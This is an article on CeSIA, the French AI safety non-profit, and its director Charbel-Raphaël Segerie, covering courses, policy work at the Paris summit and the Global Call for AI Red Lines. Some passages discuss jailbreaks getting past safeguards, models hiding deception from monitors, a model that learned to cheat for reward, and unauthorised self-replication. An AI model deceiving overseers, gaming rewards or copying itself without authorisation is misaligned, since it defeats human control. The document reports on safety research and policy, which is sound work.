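# CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and its director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie

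## From EffiSciences courses to a separate centre, 2022 to 2024

CeSIA (short for Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, the French Center for AI Safety) is a non-profit in Paris that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through policy advice, research, teaching and public campaigns. It started in March 2024 as an offshoot of EffiSciences, a French association whose members had by then taught the subject to students for two years. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded CeSIA and is its executive director. CeSIA later initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter to governments that appeared in September 2025.

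AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. CeSIA focuses mostly on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. Its oldest activity is field-building, which means running courses, bootcamps and events that bring people into the field and train them.

Two other organisations have similar names. The Center for AI Safety in the United States is separate from CeSIA, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating and securing AI, is a state body that brings together four public bodies, including the national metrology laboratory LNE (2025).

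EffiSciences began in January 2022 with the aim of directing scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century. Besides AI, it worked on biological risks and climate change. Segerie headed its AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024. His background was in machine learning. He had taken an engineering degree at the École nationale des ponts et chaussées and then the MVA master's (Mathematics, Vision, Learning) at ENS Paris-Saclay. He had also done a research internship in neuroimaging and spent a year as chief technical officer of a start-up that tried to semi-automate literature reviews. Segerie writes on his website that the technology was not mature enough at the time.

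The unit's premise was that France had many talented students who had never heard of the most serious AI risks. If the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety gained a place in French universities, as AI ethics already had, students would no longer have to choose between the subject and an academic career. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) reviewed the first year in unusual detail, including its failures.

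| Activity | Events | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamp | 2 | 36 | 16 "highly involved" in the field |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| One-day training | 3 | 45 | none given |
| EffiSciences hackathons | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | several | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 | 20 | did not work well |

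The organisers estimated that 43 people in total were highly engaged, and that their time added up to 23 full-time posts. The bar was low, since writing blog posts or studying further was enough to qualify, and the total included the unit's own founders and volunteers. Still, the table shows why the bootcamp became the main product. The hackathons cost about €12,000 and drew four times as many people as the bootcamp, but produced three highly engaged people, compared with the bootcamp's sixteen.

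### The Turing Seminar

The seminar established the unit in the universities. Segerie taught it for credit in the MVA master's, which trains many of France's future AI researchers, and at ENS Ulm, the École normale supérieure in central Paris. The first version had ten two-hour sessions and about 1,001 slides. It began with what the best AI systems could then do, then covered threat models (accounts of how such systems might cause serious harm) and ended with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Much of it was adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an existing curriculum.

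Dana and colleagues wrote that the course "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people", partly because top students wanted internships in France and could find none in AI safety. They kept it for the credibility and for the relationship with the universities. By early 2025 the two schools were teaching roughly 100 students a year, and a later edition listed by CeSIA has seven two-hour sessions and a project. In 2026, Segerie still lists head teacher of the seminar among his current posts.

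In his CV, Segerie claims that the course was the first university-accredited one on general-purpose AI safety in the EU. When CeSIA announced its launch in late 2024, it called the course the first in France and put a question mark after "continental Europe". In a short biography, Segerie calls it "one of the only" such courses in the EU. The weakest wording is the safest, since no outside survey of European courses supports the claim in his CV.

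### ML4Good

The bootcamp, Machine Learning for Good (ML4Good), was a shorter and far cheaper version of MLAB, an intensive machine-learning course in Berkeley where Segerie had been a teaching assistant. It lasted ten days, with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees in a rented country lodge, and cost about €900 per person. For the first days, participants programmed for some seven hours a day, starting with the basics of PyTorch, a standard software library, and working up to writing a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch. They then covered the basics of reinforcement learning and interpretability. In the evenings they had talks and readings on AI safety, and in the last days they worked on small projects.

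The organisers chose the short format because they thought that most of the benefit came from getting people started and that participants could pick up the remaining technical knowledge later.

EffiSciences helped groups in Switzerland and Germany run their own ML4Good camps in 2023. By 2025, when EffiSciences published *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, the network had also reached the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. Erasmus+, the European Commission's education programme, paid for some of the camps. In late 2024, CeSIA was handing the bootcamps to a dedicated organisation under Nia Gardner, who had helped set up the German camp, with a target of ten camps a year. The camps have since been shortened to eight days and split into a technical track and a governance and strategy track. ML4Good advertised places in Western and Central Europe, Canada and South Africa for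 spring 2026, and added four more European camps for the summer.

Segerie reports more than 20 replications of the camp and a 98% recommendation rate, which measures satisfaction rather than career changes. He also claims that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty camps of 20 people make 400 participants, so even with some extra camps and the university courses, hundreds of career changes would require a very high success rate or a broad definition of a career. For scale, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the entire field has the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical workers, not counting policy staff.

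There is better evidence that some alumni got relevant jobs. ML4Good lists the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI among their employers, and Segerie adds the EU AI Office and the French developer Mistral. Neither says how many alumni each employer hired, and nobody has published a comparison with similar applicants who did not attend. The early count of 16 highly involved out of 36 is still the most informative figure.

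### The AI Safety Atlas

The seminar's written material grew into a free online textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), which has nine chapters. The first four cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, and sort the risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems failing in unintended ways) and systemic effects on society. The other five are more technical and cover evaluations, specification (how to tell a system what one wants), generalisation (why a system might pursue some other goal), scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to judge) and interpretability.

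Markov Grey, a former scriptwriter for AI safety videos, is the main author and was the only person on the project full time. Segerie directs the scientific side, and Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet contributed. Open Philanthropy and Ryan Kidd provided the first funding. Kidd made his grant through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public.

In early 2025 the team asked for more funding on Manifund. Its appeal, *AI Safety Atlas*, breaks down the book's readership. More than 400 students had used the book in six months, which the team described as largely organic adoption. But ML4Good accounted for 250 a year and the two ENS courses for about 100, so roughly three quarters of the readers were in programmes that Segerie had founded or taught. Outside those programmes, about 80 people used the book in AI Safety Collab, an online programme, and 30 to 50 used it at the University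 of British Columbia in Vancouver. Both chose it again for their next round. Segerie now says that more than 1,000 students worldwide have used it.

Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7, against a target of 4.5. In a comment under the appeal, Alejandro Acelas, who was planning a bootcamp, liked a talk based on the risks chapter but thought it oversold two results in biology. In the first, language models had guided students through ordering a deadly pathogen, but the talk left out that the models' plans contained critical errors. In the second, teams had ordered the 1918 influenza virus, but a leading biosecurity expert had advised them on how to get past the screening.

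The American centre's textbook devotes more space than the Atlas to safety engineering and complex systems. It covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in a single subsection, while the Atlas covers them in much greater technical depth.

### Segerie's technical views in 2023

Segerie's research interests were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and interpretability, and he became known for doubting both. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's outputs. A second model uses these judgements to learn a reward function, which scores outputs, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. One weakness is that the reward function often picks up features that correlate with human approval and misses the reasons for it.

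*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects the method's problems. Segerie was the thirteenth of its 32 authors, though his CV cites it as "Casper, Segerie et al." At the time, the feedback came mainly from humans, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already covers the use of another AI model's judgements instead, including successful uses in language-model training. This removes much of the human labour but would not by itself stop a reward function from learning to reward the wrong things.

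His views on interpretability caused more argument. In August 2023 Segerie, who posts on the AI Alignment Forum as Charbel-Raphaël (2023), published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The essay considered 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk, from a list compiled by the researcher Neel Nanda, and rejected nearly all of them. He argued that, in general, whatever one hopes to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it.

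The main case Segerie considered was deception, because many researchers hoped to look inside a model and see whether it was only pretending to share its developers' goals. He used Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer any help against deception, and placed the field at level two. He also criticised the plan of listing every feature a network represents and checking the list for dangerous ones. A unit that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. He argued that a model is dangerous because of high-level behaviour, such as the ability to hack, which ordinary testing shows more directly.

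Segerie preferred to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis that early dangerous systems would need to reason in readable text, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave it about 60%. Segerie also criticised his own teaching, writing that he had steered too many bootcamp students towards interpretability, which took up hours of his course and attracted many of them.

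Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. But he accepted that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the topic. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on new tools that others could use to build safety techniques. Segerie had quoted another researcher on the difficulty of finding deception. That researcher replied that the other methods were even harder, and that a deceptive model would not necessarily write down its deception legibly.

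Ngo's objection has held up better than the essay's more sweeping claims. In a later review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie conceded that some of those claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can more often understand. A commenter in 2025 pointed to an OpenAI study that used them on a model that had learned in training to cheat for reward. The main behavioural test found no misalignment, but a component linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original model. This is close to what Segerie had called out of reach in the essay. He stands by its advice on priorities, which is the part that matters for CeSIA.

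### The founding of CeSIA

Segerie wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that "there is a level of coordination above which we don't die", and that no such threshold exists for interpretability. If companies and states agree not to build a dangerous system, nobody needs to inspect its insides, but even a perfect inspection tool would not protect against a careless developer who declines to use it. Only two months earlier, the EffiSciences team had planned to focus on research and leave the promotion of concrete governance measures to other organisations.

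CeSIA's founders turned this into a reason to start an organisation. They argued that AI safety is fundamentally a coordination problem, and that technical solutions will stall if policymakers and the public do not understand their purpose. They therefore looked for work that nobody else in France was likely to do. Their argument has a gap that came up in the 2023 debate, when a critic objected that most coordination work helps people act now but does little to help them act better later. Segerie admitted then that he had not made the positive case for coordination work. In its announcement, CeSIA asserted that case more than it argued for it, and promised further articles on how it would evaluate its projects.

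CeSIA's four lines of work included governance, academic field-building and public outreach. It advised officials, including on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and continued the courses. It also worked with nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. CeSIA equated this with almost a tenth of France's YouTube audience. This assumes that each view came from a different person.

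The technical work was meant to supply "new narratives" for discussions of risk. Its main product was BELLS, a benchmark that tests the safeguards placed around a language model rather than the model itself. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2% of the prompts in at least one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). This finding is more useful to officials than an abstract argument about misaligned goals.

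On Manifund the founders asked for help with a first-year budget of $338,000:

- $212,000 for salaries, covering the equivalent of six full-time posts
- $74,000 for programmes, of which $50,000 was for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops
- $52,000 for general costs such as offices, equipment and computing

They had already raised $150,000. The salaries come to about $35,000 a post, which is low for people with the machine-learning skills the centre wanted. The appeal dates CeSIA to May 2024, not March, perhaps because it was still legally part of EffiSciences at that stage. Segerie was executive director, Alexandre Variengien head of research, Florent Berthet head of operations and Manuel Bimich head of strategy, with Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University as part-time scientific director.

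Neel Nanda, whose list Segerie had criticised in detail the year before, commented on the appeal, asking whether advocacy, research and field-building were too much for such a small, new organisation. Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its focus. For the moment, Berthet replied, the activities supported one another, because courses brought in volunteers (CeSIA had more than 15) and the benchmark helped it get meetings with public institutions that had no particular reason to meet campaigners.

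By late 2024 the centre had eight employees and three freelancers. Its funders included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a Swedish foundation that the centre did not name. The centre later narrowed its work to policy, and in 2026 Segerie described a team of seven with three tracks: France, Europe and international agreements.

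## Policy work around the Paris summit, 2024 and 2025

When CeSIA started advising officials, the French government's main worry about AI was that France was falling behind. France's best hope for an AI champion was Mistral, a Paris start-up that investors had valued at about $2 billion in December 2023. Much of Mistral's strategy relied on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Officials had been enthusiastic about openness since at least 2018, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Openness suited President Emmanuel Macron's wish for a European "third way" between the United States and China, since open models might stop a few American companies from controlling the technology.

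The same aim made the government wary of new rules. France usually champions EU regulation of digital technology, but it nearly sank the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by trying to weaken the restrictions on powerful systems.

CeSIA was worried about the open release of AI models, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of those people may misuse it. It also feared that future systems might copy themselves from one machine to another without human help.

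### The national AI commission

In September 2023 the government set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission. Its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the commission's 15 experts had heard from more than 600 people. The commission published its conclusions in March 2024 as *AI: Our Ambition for France*.

The commission was mostly concerned with economic decline. It proposed €5 billion a year in public spending for five years and a €10 billion investment fund, and estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to annual French output after ten years. It discussed AI's dangers in a section titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", where it pointed out that people once feared trains and electricity too.

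The commission sorted the risks into three groups. The first is risks of imperfection, such as wrong answers and biased decisions. The second is malicious use. The commission accepted that criminals were already using AI to make convincing forgeries, but saw no sign that they would gain a permanent advantage over defenders who also used AI. It also thought that generative AI made biological or chemical weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. The third is systemic risks, which affect society as a whole. Among these, the commission worried most about a few countries and companies controlling the most advanced systems.

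The commission argued that no existing AI could outdo people at every task, let alone threaten humanity. It said such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so they should not dominate policy. It did expect machines to overtake people in more and more areas, but gradually enough to leave time to adapt.

Pouget read the report as largely dismissing the risks as hype. He also noticed the commission's recurring suspicion that talk of danger helped the dominant American companies by justifying rules that kept newcomers out. One example was a US executive order that made American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow down foreign competitors and spy on them.

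"Hype" is a little harsh, because the commission also called for vigilance. It wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, and it proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and decide how to audit AI systems against them. CeSIA could agree with both proposals.

The reasoning about catastrophe is weaker. Most of the warnings concerned systems that did not yet exist, and the limits of early 2024 systems are little evidence of what those could do. The claim about weapons rested on a single experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Less than a year later, the International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts with support from some 30 countries including France, gave a more worrying assessment. According to Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, it described evidence of emerging risks, including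 help with hacking and biological attacks.

Others in Paris held views similar to the commission's. In late 2024, parliament's science office wrote in a summary published by the Sénat that fears about AI were not always justified. Bouverot became Macron's special envoy for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France would host in February 2025. CeSIA therefore had to make its case to organisers who had already decided that catastrophic risk should not come first.

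### CeSIA's campaign before the summit

CeSIA made its main public argument in an op-ed in French, whose title translates as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI judged too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, supported the op-ed but may not have helped write it. CeSIA describes it in one place as published "with" him and in another as "supported by" him.

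The idea of red lines came up again on 14 October 2024, at an AI safety symposium that CeSIA co-organised at Sorbonne University. The speakers were Bengio; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI; and Dan Nechita, who had led the technical negotiations on the AI Act for the European Parliament. According to CeSIA, all the panellists were interested in setting red lines. Bengio had already backed the op-ed, so the panel was hardly an independent test of the idea, but it brought in Nechita, who had helped to negotiate the EU's own list of banned AI practices.

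In the morning, before the main event, CeSIA gave a sold-out two-hour tutorial for young researchers, based on the first chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*. Segerie and Markov Grey began by discussing when AI might reach human level. Grey then covered the risks, Segerie covered possible solutions, and Charles Martinet finished with 15 minutes on governance. In its recommendations for the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, mentioned the symposium as one of the events leading up to the summit.

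CeSIA also ran the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables that brought together people who would not normally discuss AI risk with one another. Participants included staff from Mistral, the software organisation Mozilla, the OECD (the club of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy) and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Three French public bodies also took part: the data protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and LNE. CeSIA later presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of the participants. A further round, on AI governance, was planned for January and February 2025 as an official side event of the summit.

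Segerie also joined the OECD's network of AI experts in 2024, and CeSIA worked with the organisation on how to set quantitative risk thresholds, meaning levels of risk that a developer should not exceed. Segerie reports two presentations at the French Senate, one before the minister for AI, and an official side event at the summit with the United Nations and two research groups, GovAI and METR. CeSIA continued to test the safeguards around AI models and report gaps. It had good access to policymakers for an organisation less than a year old, though its influence is harder to establish.

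The most specific claim of influence concerns the consultation before the summit. CeSIA reports that the final report presented to the organisers cited its submission 11 times. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* gives an outline of the exercise, which the non-profit ran with Sciences Po, the French Digital Council and two other partners. More than 10,000 citizens and over 200 experts took part, and The Future Society led the expert half. It drew out five priorities:

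- international governance of AI that includes civil society and poorer countries
- shared safety standards, with clear thresholds for oversight and a public report card on whether companies keep their commitments
- education about AI, and a task force on disruption to jobs
- environmental standards, including a ranking of models by efficiency
- AI in the public interest, for example in healthcare

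CeSIA gives the number of citations but not their subjects. The second priority is their most likely subject, given CeSIA's work on thresholds, but the outline does not attribute proposals to individual contributors. In a consultation of 200 experts, 11 citations suggest that the people compiling the report found the submission useful, though they do not show that the government adopted any of it.

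### What the summit produced

Britain had called its November 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. The French summit had five themes, which Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* listed as AI for public services, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance. Safety came mainly under trust, which the French Foreign Ministry had indicated would include anticipating "the most extreme risks" as well as visible problems such as fraud and deepfakes.

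Heads of state and government met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 at a summit co-chaired by France and India. The signatories' declaration, published in English by the Prime Minister of Canada, presented their work as a way to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides, and contained few concrete commitments. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, highlights a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study the effects on jobs, and more work on environmental impact, though without substantial promises.

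Of the consultation's priorities, jobs, the environment and public-interest AI each received some commitment, even if modest. The commitments that CSIS describes do not include the thresholds or the company report card, the proposals closest to CeSIA's work.

The declaration did include a paragraph on safety. In the French version, reproduced by the Gendarmerie nationale, the signatories agreed that trust and safety must advance and credited the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea with strengthening cooperation. But they only "noted" companies' voluntary safety commitments, which in diplomatic language falls well short of endorsing them, according to an analysis published by eTrade for all, a development initiative.

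The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration. A British spokesperson said the text did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. He also suspected, much as the French commission had, that safety rules served the big technology companies.

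Macron said that France would accelerate and declared the country back in the race. About $112 billion of investment in French AI was reported around the summit. Wildeford, an American forecaster who writes about AI policy, welcomed the money but pointed out that nobody knew over how many years it would be spent. He criticised the organisers much more harshly for relegating the International AI Safety Report to a side event and for putting no pressure on companies to improve their safety commitments. Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework and had still not done so.

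Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale after the summit that its aim had been to increase France's influence among nations, and that France had rallied others around its particular vision of AI. China and India both signed, which supports her claim to some extent. The organisers had also been open about their priorities, calling in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* for AI that serves everyone and preserves national sovereignty. But this defence does not answer the complaint about safety. France had signed the British summit's declaration, which warned of misuse and loss of control, and then had the chance to build on it as host. Some European officials were disappointed enough to tell CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end.

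For CeSIA, the official text brought no progress on the red lines that its panel had discussed in October. It had said before the summit that it might turn to international work afterwards, and it did. In 2025 Segerie and Martinet co-wrote a report with Bengio and others on how several countries might develop advanced AI together. The Global Call followed in September.

### INESIA

The government announced INESIA, the national evaluation institute, as the summit week began, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Its members are ANSSI, LNE, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Their task was to study the effects of AI, including its effects on security, and to represent France in the international network of AI safety institutes.

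INESIA has no legal structure of its own. Wildeford called it a welcome step but mainly a joint programme between existing bodies, with no new resources. He thought this could create tension between the members and would add little to the state's capacity to understand what AI companies were building. The British institute, by contrast, was set up as a technical organisation with its own staff.

CeSIA had advised the government on creating such a body and had close links with LNE, which CeSIA expected to set it up. It is hard to tell how much difference the advice made. The think tank Institut Montaigne had already called for a national AI authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (January 2024), before CeSIA existed. The national commission called for evaluation capacity two months later. CeSIA was therefore supporting an idea that already had influential backers, and the government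 adopted it in a low-cost form.

### The Code of Practice

CeSIA was also working in Brussels, where safety was more firmly on the agenda. The AI Act places broad legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI. For example, it requires companies with very powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify how. The Code of Practice provides that detail. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they meet their duties.

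The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, who wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups, could attend meetings and send written comments. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, revising after each round of comments, and the final version came out in July 2025. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

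Under the final code, providers of the most capable models should address four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies selling powerful models in France were thus expected to assess loss of control, which the French commission had treated sixteen months earlier as a hypothetical that should not drive policy.

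In late 2024 CeSIA described itself as one of the organisations involved in drafting the code. That is fair if "involved" means commenting, but CeSIA was one of hundreds of participants and did not control the wording. Segerie goes further in his CV, where he lists contributions to all three rounds and writes that CeSIA's recommendations were "included verbatim in the final draft".

This may well be true of some passage, since people who comment on draft rules often suggest exact wording and the chairs had to produce a long technical document quickly. But Segerie does not identify the passage, so it could be an entire obligation or half a sentence. "Final draft" could mean either the third draft of March 2025 or the finished code of July. Even if the wording matched exactly, other participants might have asked for the same thing. The claim currently rests on Segerie's word, and to settle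 the matter CeSIA would need to publish its dated submission next to the corresponding lines of the code.

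## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

After the Paris summit, CeSIA appealed to governments in an open letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its organisers want governments to agree internationally on which uses and behaviours of AI to ban outright. CeSIA had argued for red lines in its op-ed and at the Sorbonne symposium, but it was not the first to do so. In March 2024 a group that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and called for red lines in AI development, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Global Call drew support from beyond the sciences, including from former presidents, economists and human rights campaigners.

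### Organisers and signatories

Segerie announced the letter on the web forum LessWrong in *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*. He wrote that CeSIA had initiated it in partnership with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Segerie and Niki Iliadis, who directs The Future Society's work on global AI governance, were the lead organisers. Arthur Grimonpont drafted the letter's FAQ, and Iliadis, Su Cizem and Tereza Zoumpalova revised it substantially. CHAI's share of the work is less clear. Its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, was an organiser and its founder, Stuart Russell, signed the letter, but only CeSIA and The Future Society now manage the campaign.

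Some of Segerie's colleagues thought they could finish the project within ten days of the summit, but it took seven months. The organisers tested their message on early signatories, and the hardest choice was whether to mention human extinction. They left it out because, Segerie said, the word would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which would happen before most of the worst outcomes and seemed more concrete to policymakers. Some LessWrong readers were disappointed. One asked whether leaving superintelligence out of the examples might make the subject look less serious, and Segerie answered that a red line on self-improvement would cover the systems that came before superintelligence.

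The organisers invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", rather than the general public, to sign the letter, and they check each submission before publishing the name. The launch figures below come from the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), and the later figures come from the Global Call for AI Red Lines website.

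| Signatories | 22 September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | more than 200 | more than 300 |
| Organisations | more than 70 | more than 90 |
| Former heads of state and ministers | 9 | 11 |
| Prize winners | 10 Nobel laureates | 15 Nobel or Turing Award recipients |

The 2026 figure in the last row adds winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, so the row does not show 50% growth. The figure also seems to include three people for Nobel Peace Prizes awarded to their organisations. Ahmet Üzümcü led the chemical weapons inspectorate, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini worked on the UN's climate panel.

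No government signed the call, but several senior people at AI companies signed as individuals, including OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The organisations listed include the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but not OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, explained in *AI red lines* that he signed despite doubts about the claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human capabilities.

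### A week at the United Nations

The organisers timed the launch for the week when world leaders gather in New York for the UN General Assembly. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 in a speech at a meeting to commemorate the UN's eightieth anniversary. The caption to UN Photo's *General Assembly Commemorates 80th Anniversary of Establishment of United Nations* confirms that she spoke there and not in the general debate, where countries set out their positions.

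Two days later, Bengio briefed the Security Council. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he told members that 200 experts had come together that week to support international red lines. He also said that any agreement must be verifiable because countries may not trust one another, and that verification requires new technology.

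On 25 September the organisers presented the Call at AI Safety Connect, a side event whose founders had also co-founded The Future Society. Segerie and Iliadis discussed it there with the physicist Anthony Aguirre. According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, Iliadis raised the common fear that red lines would stop innovation, and Aguirre replied that unbridled development is not the same as progress.

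No UN body adopted the Call. On the day of the side event, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock opened the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) quoted Ressa on facts and truth but did not mention red lines.

Segerie was nevertheless encouraged, and wrote that almost all Security Council members favoured AI regulation or red lines. The statements he picked out mostly concern weapons. France opposed letting autonomous weapons make decisions of life and death. China also wanted to prevent such weapons, and said that AI must remain under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated his earlier request for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026. The debate therefore showed wide support for one red line already familiar to diplomats, but gave much less evidence of support for others.

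The press coverage was a clearer success. Segerie counted 300 media mentions and thought this "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized".

### What the signatories requested

The first two of the letter's four paragraphs describe the dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systems that people can no longer control. The signatories then ask governments for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. They want the lines to be operational, so that someone can test whether a system has crossed them, and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms".

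They also want the agreement to build on companies' existing promises. At the Seoul summit, leading developers pledged to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Segerie complains that a company can still gain an advantage over more careful competitors by setting its threshold too high or not setting one. A common threshold would remove that advantage.

The letter contains no red lines. The organisers gave examples in the FAQ but stressed that they were not endorsing any of them, because scientists and diplomats would have to negotiate the wording. Another reason, Segerie admitted, was that even the core team was unsure how to word the lines. He thought some versions would do more harm than good. He said that including one in the letter would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project".

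Critics attacked this first. On LessWrong, a user named habryka objected that the central question was what the lines were. Segerie replied that the letter was far more specific than a general plea for regulation, since it called for international prohibitions, named the risks and set a deadline. He agreed that the next step was to push for concrete lines.

Segerie also faced the objection that AI development offers no natural place to draw a red line. He answered with the example of aircraft and nuclear plants, where a regulator might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The figure could have been ten times higher or lower, but it matters more that a limit exists. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well but helps less with measurement, because aviation engineers have decades of data on failures and nobody has anything similar for loss of control over AI. The call's vagueness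 is also a problem, because people who signed the principle may well disagree about the first real prohibition. Segerie partly acknowledged this when he said the negotiations could be painful.

### Uses and behaviours

The examples in the FAQ fall into two groups. Red lines on uses restrict what people and organisations may do with AI. One would forbid handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, and another would forbid mass surveillance and social scoring. The examples gave reporters something concrete to write about. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, mentioned nuclear arsenals, autonomous weapons, surveillance and impersonation.

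Red lines on behaviours restrict what an AI system itself does. For example, it must never copy itself without human authorisation or help anyone develop biological weapons.

Segerie and his co-authors distinguished bans on use from bans on behaviour in an article for the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Under a ban on use, a system may be capable of surveillance, but nobody is allowed to deploy it for that. Under a ban on behaviour, the developer has to build a system that will not do the forbidden thing even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it, and has to demonstrate this before release. Some harms need both kinds of rule. For example, a person should not direct an AI system to impersonate someone, and the system should not claim to be human.

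### Proving a breach

According to the OECD article, self-replication is one of the easier behaviours to define because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder. The co-authors suggest defining it as an action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future, but this definition might also cover an assistant that installs useful software.

Even for self-replication, a regulator would have to settle several things, starting with what counts as a copy. One LessWrong reader pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, a long-established technique, already contain entities that replicate. Another replied that this is quite different from a program that spreads to other machines. A workable definition might require that the model copies its own weights to a computer its operator hasn't assigned to it, and that the copy then runs.

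The regulator would also have to define authorisation. If an operator tells an AI agent to keep a service running no matter what, and the agent starts a second copy of itself as a backup, lawyers could dispute whether a human approved the copy.

Evaluators could test for self-replication by placing the model in a simulated network and counting how often it replicates, but the result would depend on the tools they gave it, the network's defences and the number of attempts. A reader cited a paper whose title said that leading systems had already passed this red line. Segerie replied that the paper showed replication was possible in principle, but that the systems of 2025 could not do it at full scale on the internet. This distinction is reasonable, but the example in the FAQ does not make it. The example would prohibit systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation, which, read literally,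 could cover a model that had done so only in a laboratory.

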